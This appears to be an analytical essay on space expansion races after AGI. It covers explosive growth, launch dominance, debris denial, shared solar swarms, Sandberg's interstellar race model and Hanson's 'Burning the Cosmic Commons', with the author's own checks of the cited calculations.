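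Suppose country A starts with an output of 60 and country B with 40, and they do not trade. By the time A has grown tenfold to 600, B has reached 100. When A reaches 6,000, B has only 118, and A has 98 per cent of the total. A's lead has grown from 1.5 to 1 to 51 to 1, whereas under ordinary exponential growth it would have stayed the same. The equation soon gives infinite output, so it can describe a real economy only until limits on technology or resources slow growth. But Earth may have enough room for A to reach 6,000, which takes fewer than seven doublings of output. Human energy use could double about 13 times before it matched all the sunlight that reaches the planet.

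Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade with each other grow more like a single economy. The United States, with about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow a bloc of all the others. Davidson calculates that the leader would need more than half. The United States could conceivably reach that share, since Britain's grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a comparable rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half, but they would also have to stop their technology from spreading, which would mean blocking profitable sales and growing more slowly for a while. Davidson thinks the leading country probably could outgrow the world if it did this, but is unsure that any country would.

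A single company would find it harder still. Davidson imagines a company with a monopoly on the best AI and a trillion dollars' worth of machines, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. To overtake everyone else, the company would have to double its machines nine times, since 2⁹ is 512. If its monopoly lasted nine more months, the machines would have to double every month, but Davidson expects them to take about a year to double soon after AGI. The government would also have strong national security reasons to step in. Davidson later judged the scenario more plausible for a company whose AI had already improved itself far beyond AGI.

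Even if growth on Earth produced a clear leader, expansion into space could decide whether it stayed the leader. Davidson considers a country that has 90 per cent of world output because its technology is better. Eventually its technology reaches the limits of what is possible, and the others catch up. But if it takes 90 per cent of the solar system while it is ahead, the others will have only a tenth of the energy even after they match its technology. Expansion in proportion to present strength therefore preserves the balance of power at the time of the expansion. A country that expects to be overtaken would want to expand at once, while one that is catching up would want everyone to wait.

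### Could a leader shut the others in?

The United States already has a large lead in launching things into space. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that SpaceX conducts five of every six American launches. In November 2026, Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, introduced a podcast in which Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying.

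If that share let the United States land 99 times as much machinery as everyone else, its lead would equal about 6.6 doubling times. If the machinery doubled every year, that would be more than six years and very hard to overcome. If it doubled every month, a rival could cancel the lead by developing self-sufficient factories seven months earlier. The podcast also covers advantages that this calculation leaves out. Good orbital positions are scarce, whoever arrives first gets more chances to improve its designs, and material mined in space doesn't have to be launched from Earth.

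Parrack and Davidson also discuss whether the United States could "pull up the ladder" and keep its rivals out of space. Rivals could resist by jamming or hacking US systems, using lasers from the ground, or attacking US launch sites. Parrack and Davidson separately ask whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build that capability but hold back from using it.

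Fin Moorhouse examines a cruder way to close off space in *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (Forethought, 2025). An actor could send out self-sustaining machines that could build an industry, then fill the orbits around Earth with debris so that nobody else could follow. By the time others found a way through, the first actor might be too strong to dislodge.

Moorhouse concludes that trying to block launches with debris would probably fail. A rocket leaving Earth crosses the crowded orbits in minutes, while a satellite stays in them for years, so debris that ruins satellites may barely affect departures. Moorhouse expects about one launch in two million to end in a collision at present. On pessimistic assumptions, about 78 per cent of launches would still get through after a runaway chain of accidental collisions. Debris spread on purpose could be much worse, but better shielding would stop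 a lot of it, and inspectors could check cargo for it before launch.

Other countries would also fight back. Launch sites are hard to hide and easy to sabotage, and Moorhouse points out that they could rush out their own craft before debris blocked the way. Those craft would only need to stop or delay the first mover, not found a new civilisation. An aggressor strong enough to defeat the whole world in such a fight could have taken over Earth directly, without using debris. Moorhouse does not settle how long a lead the first mover would need. If its machines kept doubling, they could multiply by two or by four thousand during a year of blocked launches, depending on how fast they copied themselves.

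Moorhouse at first thought the idea potentially very important, but wrote in a reply to readers of the LessWrong copy that it seemed much less so after investigation. Debris may not be the best way to block access to space, though. A shorter version, Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, notes that militaries very likely already study how to stop nuclear missiles while their engines are still burning, and that a power able to do this could presumably stop space rockets too.

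### Could several powers share the Sun?

Stone doubts that several powers could share the Sun for long, even if they reached it at about the same time and none could shut the others out, because one power could put its collectors closer to the Sun and shade another's. The second power would respond by building closer still, and so on, until the collectors could no longer shed their heat or began to melt. Whoever had the best design for those conditions might take all the light.

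Moving inwards also saves material. A swarm at half Mercury's distance from the Sun needs only a quarter of the area to catch the same light as one at Mercury's distance, though its temperature would be about 620 °C instead of about 360 °C. Iron would melt at about an eighth of Mercury's distance, where a full swarm would need less than a sixtieth of the area, but electronics would fail much farther out. The outer swarm would still receive the inner one's waste heat, but it could extract much less useful work from that heat than from sunlight.

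Shading matters only when a swarm is nearly complete, however. An inner collector orbits faster than an outer one, so it cannot stay between the outer one and the Sun. On average, an inner swarm blocks the same fraction of the light as the fraction of the sky it covers. A power that covered a thousandth of the sky would have billions of times humanity's present energy, but its neighbours would lose only a thousandth of their light. The swarm would have to double several more times before shading became a serious grievance, which would give the powers time to negotiate.

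The powers would have to divide the sunlight by limiting how much each could build and how close to the Sun. Giving each its own sector of the sky would not work, because collectors orbit the Sun and would keep crossing into other sectors.

A power that controlled the Sun's energy could also control who left the solar system. Stone compares two actors around 2040, one that sends a spacecraft straight to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, and one that first builds a swarm around the Sun. Rockets would be extremely costly for the first actor. If it instead used lasers to push its craft and later slow it down, the second actor could interfere with the beam, and the craft might travel too slowly or fail to brake and shoot past the star. The second actor could also use its swarm to launch probes to thousands of stars. Stone therefore expects an actor who wants the galaxy to try to take the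 Sun first.

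## Does the first to launch win the stars?

Stone compares an early start with a large supply of energy. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) works out how much each matters when two groups from the same solar system compete to settle everything within reach. If each can see what the other is doing, the group with more resources takes everything. Launching first matters less than it does inside the solar system, because over interstellar distances a faster probe can leave years later and still arrive first. But launching first matters again once everyone's probes fly at the same top speed.

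### How resources become speed

Suppose a group owns resources of mass *R*. It makes a fraction *f* of them into *N* probes of mass *m* each, and uses the rest as fuel. Sandberg assumes technology so mature that it can turn any matter completely into energy. That is generous, since fusion in the Sun converts less than 1 per cent of its fuel. The top speed follows in four steps:

1. The probes together weigh *fR*. The remaining matter, (1 − *f*)*R*, supplies (1 − *f*)*Rc*² of energy.
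2. Accelerating the probes takes (γ − 1)*fRc*². As in the launch calculations for the six-hour plan, γ is 1 for an object at rest and grows without limit as it approaches light speed.
3. Setting the two energies equal cancels *R* and *c*² and leaves γ = 1/*f*.
4. Because γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²), the speed is *v* = *c*√(1 − *f*²).

| Share of resources made into probes | Speed, as a share of light speed |
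|---|---|
| 90% | 44% |
| 50% | 87% |
| 10% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 99.995% |

With the same resources, raising a fleet's speed from 87 to 99.5 per cent of light speed cuts its size to a fifth.

The formula for speed does not include total resources *R*, because a group with twice the resources can send twice as many probes at the same speed. If it sends the same number instead, their γ doubles, since γ = *R*/(*Nm*). When two fleets are the same size, the richer group's fleet is always faster.

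A group that wants to reach a whole sphere of targets quickly should send its probes to distant targets faster than those to nearby ones, so that they all arrive at the same moment. Most of a sphere's volume lies near its surface, so energy saved on nearby targets is better used on distant ones. Sandberg calculates that the fastest probes in such a fleet could approach light speed with 27 per cent of the resources made into probes. The integral behind that figure is actually 4/(3π), or about 42 per cent, which makes the plan somewhat easier.

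### What limits the speed

A probe also has to stop. With the best conceivable rocket, which would turn all its fuel into light, a probe must weigh 3.7 times its payload to stop from 87 per cent of light speed, and 20 times its payload to stop from 99.5 per cent. With a fusion rocket that has an exhaust speed of 12 per cent of light speed, it must weigh about 64,000 times its payload to stop from 87 per cent.

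Existing designs fall well short of that. *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (Bailer-Jones, 2026) describes Daedalus, a British spacecraft design from the 1970s. Daedalus would have weighed more than 50,000 tonnes, almost all of it fuel, and its exhaust would have left at 3.3 per cent of light speed. It would have carried 450 tonnes past Barnard's Star, six light years away, without stopping. Laser fusion has so far released about a ten-thousandth of the energy that Daedalus needed from each fuel pellet.

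A probe could save fuel by braking with a magnetic sail, a superconducting loop whose field drags on the charged gas between the stars. Bailer-Jones reports that these sails would be tens or hundreds of kilometres across and weigh tonnes, so they would suit only heavy craft, not a 30-gram replicator.

Dust also limits how fast a probe can travel. Sandberg assumes that a probe survives a collision only if the energy released is less than the energy needed to break all its chemical bonds, at most about 66 million joules per kilogram. To survive hitting a grain of 2.5 millionths of a gram, a 30-gram probe could travel at no more than 13 per cent of light speed, a one-kilogram probe at 63 per cent and a ten-kilogram probe at 97 per cent. Fast probes are heavy anyway because they carry braking fuel, so Sandberg expects that in most cases the need to stop will limit speed more than dust does.

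At lower speeds, ordinary shielding seems to be enough. According to *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* (2016), a craft at 20 per cent of light speed would lose about half a millimetre of its surface to dust after passing through roughly 15 per cent of the gas on the way to Alpha Centauri. At that rate, it would lose about three millimetres over the whole journey. Nobody has tested this in a laboratory, and Bailer-Jones warns that no shield would stop the largest grains.

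The thin gas between the stars hits a fast probe as a beam of radiation. Sandberg estimates that at 87 per cent of light speed the beam delivers 46 kilowatts per square metre, about 34 times the strength of sunlight at Earth. A cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7 per cent of light speed. A needle of the same length, one square centimetre in cross-section, could reach 99.995 per cent before getting that hot.

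Gangwar (2026), in *Analytical Scaling of Relativistic Drag in the Interstellar Medium*, is far more pessimistic. Gangwar calculates that a sphere of ten-metre radius moving at 99 per cent of light speed would absorb 116 kilowatts per square metre, and concludes that no passive material could survive. That does not follow, because a surface at about 920 °C can radiate that much heat. Gangwar's own formula gives about 1.5 megawatts per square metre, more than ten times the published figure. Tungsten could radiate even that at about 2,000 °C.

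Besides causing heat damage, the particles break up the material they hit and can ruin electronics. A magnetic field could deflect charged particles, but *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020) points out that much of the gas is electrically neutral and would pass straight through. Armstrong and Sandberg mention that a lightweight shield flying ahead of the probe might help by stripping electrons from the atoms, so that the field could deflect the resulting ions.

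A group with more resources can use more energy and carry more braking fuel, but it must still fly through the same gas and dust. If the gas and dust limit speed, a rich group and a poor one could end up flying about equally fast.

### The richer group wins

Below that ceiling, Sandberg's race has two groups with the same technology start from the same place at the same time. The richer group sends probes of the same mass to the same targets as its rival and uses whatever it has left to make them faster, so it arrives first everywhere.

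A small difference in resources is enough to win the race. Suppose both groups send equal fleets, the poorer group's probes fly at 87 per cent of light speed, and the richer group has 1 per cent more resources. The richer group's probes would reach a star ten light years away two weeks earlier, and a star 100,000 light years away about 380 years earlier. The richer group would therefore get all the stars they compete for, whereas on Earth a group with 1 per cent more than its rival can expect only a roughly equal share of whatever they compete for.

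The poorer group can respond by sending fewer, faster probes. Suppose, for illustration, that group A has 80 units of resources, group B has 20, and there are 100 stars worth having. If both spread their resources evenly, A puts 0.8 units into each star, B puts in 0.2, and A wins them all. B could instead put one unit into each of 20 stars and win those. But if A learns which 20 B has chosen, it can put slightly more than one unit into each and still have nearly 60 units for the other 80 stars, where B has sent nothing.

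Game theorists call this kind of contest a Colonel Blotto game. The poorer group's best hope is to choose its stars at random and keep the choice secret, which is why Sandberg expects hidden information and randomised plans to matter so much. The richer group can win every star only if it sees where its rival's probes are going in time to commit more resources to the same stars. Otherwise, the poorer group can take a share.

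### When it pays to wait

Suppose one probe leaves now at speed *v*₁ and another leaves *d* years later at a higher speed *v*₂. Over a distance *L*, the first probe arrives after *L*/*v*₁ years and the other after *d* + *L*/*v*₂ years, so the later probe arrives first if *L*(1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂) is greater than *d*. Over a billion light years, at close to light speed, a speed gain of one part in a billion makes up for a one-year delay.

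The rule also shows that an early start gives little protection against a faster probe launched later. The table below gives the distance within which a probe that leaves ten years early still arrives first.

| Speed of the early probe | Speed of the later probe | Early probe wins within |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 80% | 13 light years |
| 80% | 90% | 72 light years |
| 90% | 99% | 99 light years |
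| 99% | 99.9% | 1,100 light years |

The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so in every row the later probe reaches nearly all of it first. But if the two probes travel at the same speed, the later one never catches up.

Writers on spaceflight call the risk of being overtaken by a later, faster ship the incentive trap. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller, 2017) reports that the top speed of vehicles doubled about every 15 years from a steam locomotive of 1804 to the Voyager 1 spacecraft. At that pace, waiting leads to an earlier arrival only for journeys that would take more than about 22 years with present technology. A group that could reach a star in 100 years by launching now would arrive soonest if it waited 33 years to launch, and the whole process would take 55 years.

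Waiting for a faster ship means arriving sooner if the journey would otherwise take longer than the doubling time of ship speed divided by the natural logarithm of 2. If AI cut the doubling time to one year, that would apply to any journey longer than about 17 months, which includes every trip to another star. But the advantage would end after about 13 doublings, which would raise speed from Voyager 1's to half the speed of light, because speed cannot double again after that. The advantage of waiting might therefore hold back a race for a decade or two after AGI, but no longer if research went that fast.

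Sandberg infers that rational rivals may wait until their technology is mature. The richer group has the most reason to wait, because it wins once technology stops improving. Launching early gives its rival a chance to win with a better engine, so the richer group should launch early only if the remaining improvements are too small to cancel its advantage in resources.

For the same reason, the poorer group is certain to lose if everyone waits until the end, so it may do better to launch early and in secret. Sandberg notes this temptation but doesn't estimate how much the group could gain. By the delay rule, its early probes would keep only nearby stars if the rival found out and sent faster probes, but they would keep more if the rival went on waiting, unaware that the race had begun.

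The rule is also a weaker reason for restraint than it looks, because it only determines which probe arrives first. A group that can launch twice can send slow probes now and fast ones later, and the slow ones will still reach the nearest stars first. Waiting is clearly better only when an early launch would use up resources needed for the later one.

A small advantage in speed can also make up for a much longer delay between galaxies. In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014), one civilisation expands at 50 per cent of light speed and needs 10 million years to fill each region after its probes arrive. Another expands at 52 per cent but needs 100 million years. The first controls more of the universe early on, but the second eventually overtakes it. Under the delay rule, the crossover is about 1.2 billion light years out, ignoring the expansion of the universe.

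### Gathering resources on the way

So far, each group has used only the resources it had at home. Sandberg also considers a group that first takes over the nearest stars and uses them to power a faster launch. In the example, two groups race to a destination 200 light years away. Group 1 has 80 per cent of the solar system's resources, flies straight there at 83 per cent of light speed, and arrives after 240 years. Group 2 has 20 per cent. If it flew straight there, it would travel at only 55 per cent of light speed and arrive after 361 years.

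Group 2 instead spreads outwards at 55 per cent of light speed, claiming stars as it goes, so its resources grow with the cube of the time it spends gathering them. After about 12 years it has spread nearly seven light years. At Sandberg's assumed density of 0.004 solar systems' worth of resources per cubic light year, it then controls more than five solar systems' worth, about seven times as much as group 1 started with. It uses all of this to launch at almost 99 per cent of light speed and arrives after 214 years, 26 years ahead of group 1. Group 2 would arrive first only if it gathered for between 7 and 40 years.

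The example leaves out a delay that would change the result. Sandberg mentions in a footnote that it might take about 40 years to put newly claimed resources to use. With that delay, group 2 would arrive after 254 years, too late to win. If the other numbers stayed the same, the race would have to be longer than about 275 light years for group 2 to win by gathering resources.

The Sun's neighbourhood also has fewer stars than the average density implies. The only ones within seven light years are the three of Alpha Centauri and Barnard's Star. The speeds in the example ignore the material needed to make the probes. They imply a fleet weighing about as much as the solar system, which neither group could build. If group 1 built a fleet less than half that size, the fleet could still fly at 83 per cent of light speed, but group 2 could not match it until it had gathered more material.

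These objections matter little over longer distances. If the destination were two million light years away, group 1 would take 2.4 million years, and group 2 could arrive about 400,000 years earlier even after spending centuries gathering resources. Stopping to speed up again also helps slow intergalactic probes go farther, because the expansion of the universe steadily reduces their speed. Stuart Armstrong calculated for Sandberg that a probe launched once at half the speed of light can reach about 4 billion light years. If it stops every billion years to speed up again, it can reach about 7.5 billion, and so more than six times the volume.

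Sandberg calls group 1's plan a major strategic mistake. With four times the resources, group 1 could have sent faster probes to the same nearby stars, claimed them, and then launched for the distant target. Its probes would reach Alpha Centauri in just over 5 years at 83 per cent of light speed, while group 2's would need almost 8. Gathering resources at nearby stars therefore helps the poorer group only if the richer one neglects to do so.

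If both groups gather resources, the race for the galaxy depends on a few nearby stars. Over such short distances, the launch date matters. A probe 10 per cent faster than one travelling at half the speed of light would save only nine months on the way to Alpha Centauri, but 18,000 years across the Milky Way. In the example, group 2 could reach Alpha Centauri first by leaving three years before group 1. The three stars there together have about twice the mass of the Sun, so if group 2 kept them and learned to use them, it would become the richer group. A small early launch that nobody noticed could then reverse the result of the race.

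### If everyone flies at the same speed

How much resources matter depends on how soon the probes reach the maximum speed that dust and radiation allow. In a race within the Milky Way, they could reach it quickly. A group with a fifth of the Sun's output and perfectly efficient launchers could, in one year, send 17 one-tonne probes at 99 per cent of light speed to each of the galaxy's 250 billion stars. A group with four times as much energy could send more probes, but they would arrive no sooner if 99 per cent were the practical limit.

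A group with extra resources could still send spare probes in case some failed. Sandberg compares these probes to lottery tickets, since near the limit each group is gambling that its own probe will survive the journey and its rival's will not. The richer group can send more probes to the safe targets and push the poorer one towards targets that are dangerous to reach. The competition also tempts both groups to fly faster than is safe. Sandberg expects the resources needed to reach the limit to be a small share of what the settlers could eventually claim.

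If all probes travel at the same speed, the first to leave arrives first at every star, by exactly its head start. Sandberg acknowledges that this makes launching first more tempting. Until technology is mature and energy is plentiful, a faster probe is likely to overtake an early launch. After that, each year of restraint risks losing every distant star to a rival who launches first.

Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilisation*, finds a similar effect between civilisations in different galaxies. If a young civilisation can already see another one expanding, a higher speed limit helps it only up to a point, beyond which the other's head start outweighs the gain. At speeds close to that of light, the other civilisation's settlers arrive soon after the light that reveals them. A head start could even become permanent if settlers got too far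 away for their pursuers ever to reach them, a possibility that Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) explore in *Outrunning the law*.

### Would a claim hold?

Reaching a star first matters little if a later arrival can take it. Sandberg assumes that nobody can, because settlers able to turn matter into energy could threaten to destroy their resources rather than surrender them. An invader would then have used a great deal of its own resources and gained nothing. But the threat works only against an invader that wants the resources. It would not deter one that wanted the settlers gone or was happy to see a rival destroy its own resources.

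Carrying out the threat would also be difficult. To burn up a star like the Sun within a century, the defenders would have to release energy faster than all the stars of the Milky Way put together. They could scatter the planets with far less energy, and an invader without its own material would need planets or asteroids to build anything. But an invader that brought material could still collect the star's light.

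The defenders have other advantages. An invader has to slow down, and its engine exhaust would point at the defenders it hoped to surprise. If it sent projectiles that never slowed down, the defenders could nudge them off course with far less energy than it took to launch them. These advantages are strongest between galaxies, where an attacker would be aiming with information millions of years old. They are weaker between neighbouring stars, because the information is only a few years old, and who can gather resources first depends on those nearby stars.

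A replicator is weakest just after it lands, when it has not yet built enough to burn a star, scatter a planet or deflect anything. If a rival's replicator lands a year later, the two have to compete for the system much as two powers would have competed for the Sun. How much the first one's head start helps depends on how quickly the machines double. If they double slowly, the first to land would probably have to share the star or fight for it.

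## Would a race consume the resources it is run for?

Settlers racing for the stars would have to use resources from the systems they had already reached. If every colony used most of what it found to get to the next system first, the winners might keep rather little. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models a race of this kind. Sandberg concludes that settlers would need only a tiny share of what they reached. The two disagree mostly because Sandberg models faster and longer flights.

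### Hanson's wave of settlers

In Hanson's model, space is nearly empty apart from "oases" such as stars. A seed lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which builds up resources and then sends out its own seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in an unsettled oasis, so it belongs to whoever lands first. Hanson thinks such rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds flying at a large fraction of light speed.

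A race can arise even if no settlers want one, as long as their habits differ, they pass those habits on to their colonies and they are free to act on them. Settlers who linger fall behind, so after enough generations the leading edge contains only those with the highest average speed that a lineage can keep up without dying out.

If a colony stays *T* years before launching, and its seeds then fly *D* light years at speed *v*, the front advances at *D* ÷ (*T* + *D*/*v*). For example, if each hop is 10 light years at half the speed of light, each flight lasts 20 years. The front then moves at 0.083 of light speed if colonies stay 100 years, and at 0.14 if they stay 50. Settlers who stay 50 years would cross 100,000 light years in 700,000 years instead of 1.2 million, and would find every oasis on the way unoccupied.

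The seeds in Hanson's model travel much farther than the distance between neighbouring stars, and these longer hops change where competitive pressure is strongest. The table gives the front's speed as a fraction of the speed of light.

| Length of hop | 100-year stay, flying at 50% of light speed | 50-year stay, flying at 50% | 100-year stay, flying at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light years | 0.083 | 0.14 | 0.091 |
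| 100 light years | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 light years | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.90 |

When star systems are close together, settlers gain most by shortening their stay in each one, so the race favours those who strip a system and leave. When systems are far apart, the length of the stay hardly matters, and settlers gain most by flying faster.

A colony that leaves too early can't build enough seeds to replace itself. If it launches *N* seeds and on average one in *A* survives the flight, it can expect *N*/*A* survivors. When that number is above one, the colony could have left a little earlier or aimed a little farther and still replaced itself. Settlers who do so become the new leading edge, until there is no surplus left to trade for speed. Hanson concludes that at the leading edge only one seed from each colony survives on average, whether the colony launches ten or ten trillion.

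The settlers also have reason to build tougher seeds. Suppose only one seed in a trillion survives the flight, and that the danger is the same in every light year. If engineers halve the danger, one in a million survives, so a colony would spend up to a million times as many resources on each better seed. Halving the danger again raises survival to one in a thousand. The race can therefore consume a great deal without producing more colonies, because competitors have to match each improvement.

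The colony launches its seeds when waiting another year would no longer help them gain on the front. Suppose the front moves at a third of light speed, seeds fly at half of light speed, and 1 per cent of them are lost in each light year. If the colony is growing by 5 per cent a year, waiting a year gives it 5 per cent more seeds, enough to aim about 5 light years farther with the same number of survivors. The wait and the longer flight together add 11 years, so the extra distance is gained at about 0.45 of light speed. That is faster than the front, so the colony should wait. Once growth has slowed to 1 per cent, another year of waiting adds only one light year of range and takes three years in all, which merely keeps pace with the front, so the colony should launch.

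Hanson concludes that settlers who want their descendants to stay competitive should not leave the solar system in earnest until growth at home begins to slow. Sandberg gives rivals a different reason to wait, which is that their engines might improve. Hanson's model leaves this out because it holds technology fixed.

### Crowding behind the front

Most lineages fall behind the leading edge by chance, into regions where others have already taken the good oases. Hanson finds that these settlers stay longer at each oasis and accept poorer ones. If they can't toughen their seeds, they also send more seeds at lower speeds.

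They also devote more resources to finding out which oases are free. Suppose nine oases in ten are occupied. A seed that picks one at random has a 10 per cent chance of finding it free. If its instruments make an occupied oasis look free only a tenth as often as a free one, then an oasis that looks free has a 53 per cent chance of being free. Such instruments become more valuable as fewer free oases remain.

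In Hanson's model, some oases stay empty however crowded the competition becomes. A colony can build only so many seeds, and its lineage shrinks once too few of them would find a free oasis. Hanson also expected the wave to leave behind many used-up oases and crashed seeds.

Settlers in a race ignore anything that yields its resources too slowly. If the settlement front moves at a third of light speed and at least 1 per cent of seeds are lost per light year, no colony would accept growth below 0.5 per cent a year, even if its seeds could travel at light speed. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks.

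In Hanson's model, a region still contains vast resources after a race has passed through it. He built the model partly to explain why the sky looks so unused. A survey of 230 nearby stars like the Sun had found that less than 1 per cent of the light from each was being intercepted. On Hanson's account, a wave of settlers could have passed those stars long ago and left their light alone because collecting it takes too long. Hanson gives no figure for the share of resources that the race would consume.

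Hanson allows that slower settlers might follow the first wave and live on what it passed over. If this second wave moved at less than 79 per cent of the first one's speed, at any given time it would have covered less than half the volume, since 0.79 cubed is about 0.49, though it could keep expanding.

### How much could burn?

A colony that runs on sunlight could use all the energy it collected in a century on the race and leave its star almost unchanged. In that time, a complete swarm of collectors around a star like the Sun would capture about a fifty-millionth of the light the star will give off over its remaining five billion years or so. With perfectly efficient launchers, that would be enough energy to send more than 8,000 one-tonne probes to each star in the Milky Way at 99 per cent of light speed.

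Burning the planets as well would do much more harm than their share of the solar system's mass (about one part in 750) suggests, because later settlers would need that material to build collectors.

The loss would be far greater if settlers could turn the star itself into energy. In theory, small black holes could do this by converting whatever fell into them into radiation. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, and it would have to work quickly to be useful in a race, because the years spent burning the star would lengthen the colony's stay before the next hop. That delay would be ruinous over hops of 10 light years but would hardly matter over hops of a million light years.

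Sandberg's settlers can turn any matter wholly into energy, yet their race still consumes little. One solar system's worth of mass, divided between probes and the energy to launch them, could send 5.4 × 10¹⁹ kilograms of probes to each of 10 billion stars at 96 per cent of light speed. Sending a single one-tonne probe to each star would take about one part in 54 quadrillion of the solar system. For all 10²² stars that Sandberg counts in the reachable universe, the same mass would supply about 54,000 tonnes of probes per star. (Sandberg prints a figure ten times smaller, apparently a slip.)

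Higher speeds would not change this by much. To launch probes with a γ of 100 million, far beyond what dust and gas would allow, settlers would need resources from a region 464 times as wide as for 87 per cent of light speed. The solar system has enough for the slower launch, so the faster one would take at most 100 million solar systems. Those are the systems of one in 2,500 stars in the Milky Way, and a negligible share of the reachable universe.

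Near light speed, going faster saves little time. A probe at 99 per cent of light speed takes only about 1,000 years longer than light to cross 100,000 light years. But arriving even a day earlier is enough to win a race, so racers would keep using more resources to go faster until dust and gas made any further increase impractical.

### Why the number of hops matters

Sandberg assumes a single launch from one place, whereas in Hanson's model each colony must use resources to found the next, so colonization keeps consuming resources as it spreads.

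In the worst case, every colony burns its whole system to reach the next one until there is nowhere left to go, so only the last generation's resources survive. If settlers fill a sphere in *k* equal hops from the centre, that generation holds the outermost shell, which is 1 − (1 − 1/*k*)³ of the volume.

| Hops from centre to edge | Share of the matter that survives |
|---|---|
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 70% |
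| 10 | 27% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

These figures assume that matter is spread evenly and that settlers can burn a star quickly, so they are an upper limit on the loss. They also show that the same greed could waste almost nothing or almost everything. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, settlers would have a reason to burn only the star where a probe first lands in each galaxy, because the probes to that galaxy's other stars launch from there. A galaxy has tens of billions of stars, so the loss would be small.

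Whether Hanson's selection has time to work also depends on the number of hops. Suppose one settler in a million belongs to a lineage that gains 10 per cent on the others in each generation. That lineage would make up about half of the settlers after 145 generations. With hops of 10 light years, this would happen within 1,500 light years of the Sun, a small part of the galaxy. After only two or three generations, the lineage would still be about one settler in a million. Even a lineage that gained tenfold in each generation would be only one in a thousand after three.

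Selection depends on differences, but machines could copy themselves far more faithfully than animals do. Error-correcting codes can compare spare copies of a probe's instructions and repair damage. If goals don't drift, selection can act only on differences among the settlers who first left the solar system. Hanson assumes that settlers' values vary or change enough for selection to matter, which becomes less plausible as hops get longer.

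Hanson's seeds fail more often the farther they fly, so the quickest way to cover a great distance is to stop often. His 2008 essay, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, assumes that nobody will build a seed able to travel a million light years quickly and reliably, while Armstrong and Sandberg assume that probes can cross billions. Which assumption is right depends on how reliable very old machines are and how much dust lies between galaxies, which nobody has measured well enough. Even under Hanson's limit, a seed could fly directly to any star in the Milky Way. If such flights worked, most of the hops inside a galaxy would disappear, and resources would be burned only on the routes between galaxies.

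### Would settlers with other goals lose?

*Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* describes the hardest version of the problem as competition from settlers with "locust-like" values, who care only about growing and consuming as fast as possible. Settlers who want anything else, such as worlds full of happy people, seem bound to be at some disadvantage, and even a small disadvantage is fatal if repeated often enough.

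Critics reply that such settlers could race exactly as the locusts do and postpone building happy worlds until there was nowhere left to race to. Their probes would only need instructions for when to stop, which would add almost nothing to the enormous amount of information a probe must hold anyway. If the instructions slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would arrive less than four days late after a journey of 10 billion light years, and chance differences in the dust along the way would affect its arrival time more.

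The argument holds only if the race ends. In an endless universe, even that handicap would eventually let the locusts surround everyone else. In ours, the expansion of space puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, so settlers with other goals have no reason to burn the last oases, which have no frontier beyond them. They could stop well before that, once burning another system would gain them too little to matter.

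Hanson similarly concedes in the 2008 essay that settlers can stay competitive for a long time while diverting a tiny fraction of their resources to people who give up the race and stay at oases far behind the front. Competition selects only weakly against this diversion.

The reply shows that decent settlers can keep up with locusts, but not that they can do so without using up much of their resources. If winning requires every colony to burn its system, the decent settlers will have to burn theirs too and build happy worlds with whatever is left. They also have to launch on time, because a power that spent a century deciding how to use the stars would give a century's head start to a rival that didn't care and launched at once.

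### Rivals at the speed limit

Sandberg makes two exceptions to the finding that racing is cheap. The first is a journey so dangerous that settlers must send vast numbers of probes to get one through. The second is the contest at the speed limit, in which rivals buy extra probes as lottery tickets. (Sandberg writes the chance of winning as *R*₁/*R*₂, one side's resources over the other's, which makes sense as odds but not as a probability.)

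In a standard economic model of such contests, each side's expected share of the prize equals its share of the total spending. Suppose A and B each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. If A spends *a* and B spends *b*, A can expect to end up with ½ − *a* + *a*/(*a* + *b*) galaxies. An extra unit of spending uses up one unit and brings in *b*/(*a* + *b*)², so A keeps spending until that gain falls to one. B does the same. The two sides are alike, so *a* = *b* = ¼.

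Each side starts with half a galaxy, burns half of that in the race and wins half of the new galaxy, so it finishes with three-quarters of a galaxy. If they had agreed to split the prize, each would have had a whole one. The race destroys a quarter of everything the two could have shared, without changing how the new galaxy is divided. The waste grows with the number of rivals. With *n* equal rivals, total spending comes to (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize, which is half for two rivals and 90 per cent for ten, provided they have that much to spend.

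If the prize is instead 100 galaxies, each side would like to spend 25, but it has only half a galaxy, so it spends everything. Together they use up the home galaxy, which is one galaxy out of a total of 101. A prize much larger than the stakes can therefore lead rivals to spend everything they have without wasting much of the total. The waste becomes serious only if the winners repeat the contest many times for prizes that are no longer much larger than their holdings, as in the case of many short hops.

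The lottery also depends on chance. If probes reliably arrived, the side that launched first would win, and its rival would gain nothing by sending a million more. Extra probes are worth sending only when the order of arrival is uncertain, or when both sides land and have to fight, so that numbers decide the battle.

The second possibility is more worrying because it could keep the contest going after every system had an owner. Hanson's 1998 model leaves out differences in the resources needed to defend an oasis, and the 2008 essay assumes that even a moderately developed colony can defend itself with far fewer resources than an attacker would need. Sandberg assumes that claims are inviolable. If these assumptions are wrong, the last generation can't stop spending either, because it has to arm itself, and the surviving shares in the table of hops would be too high.

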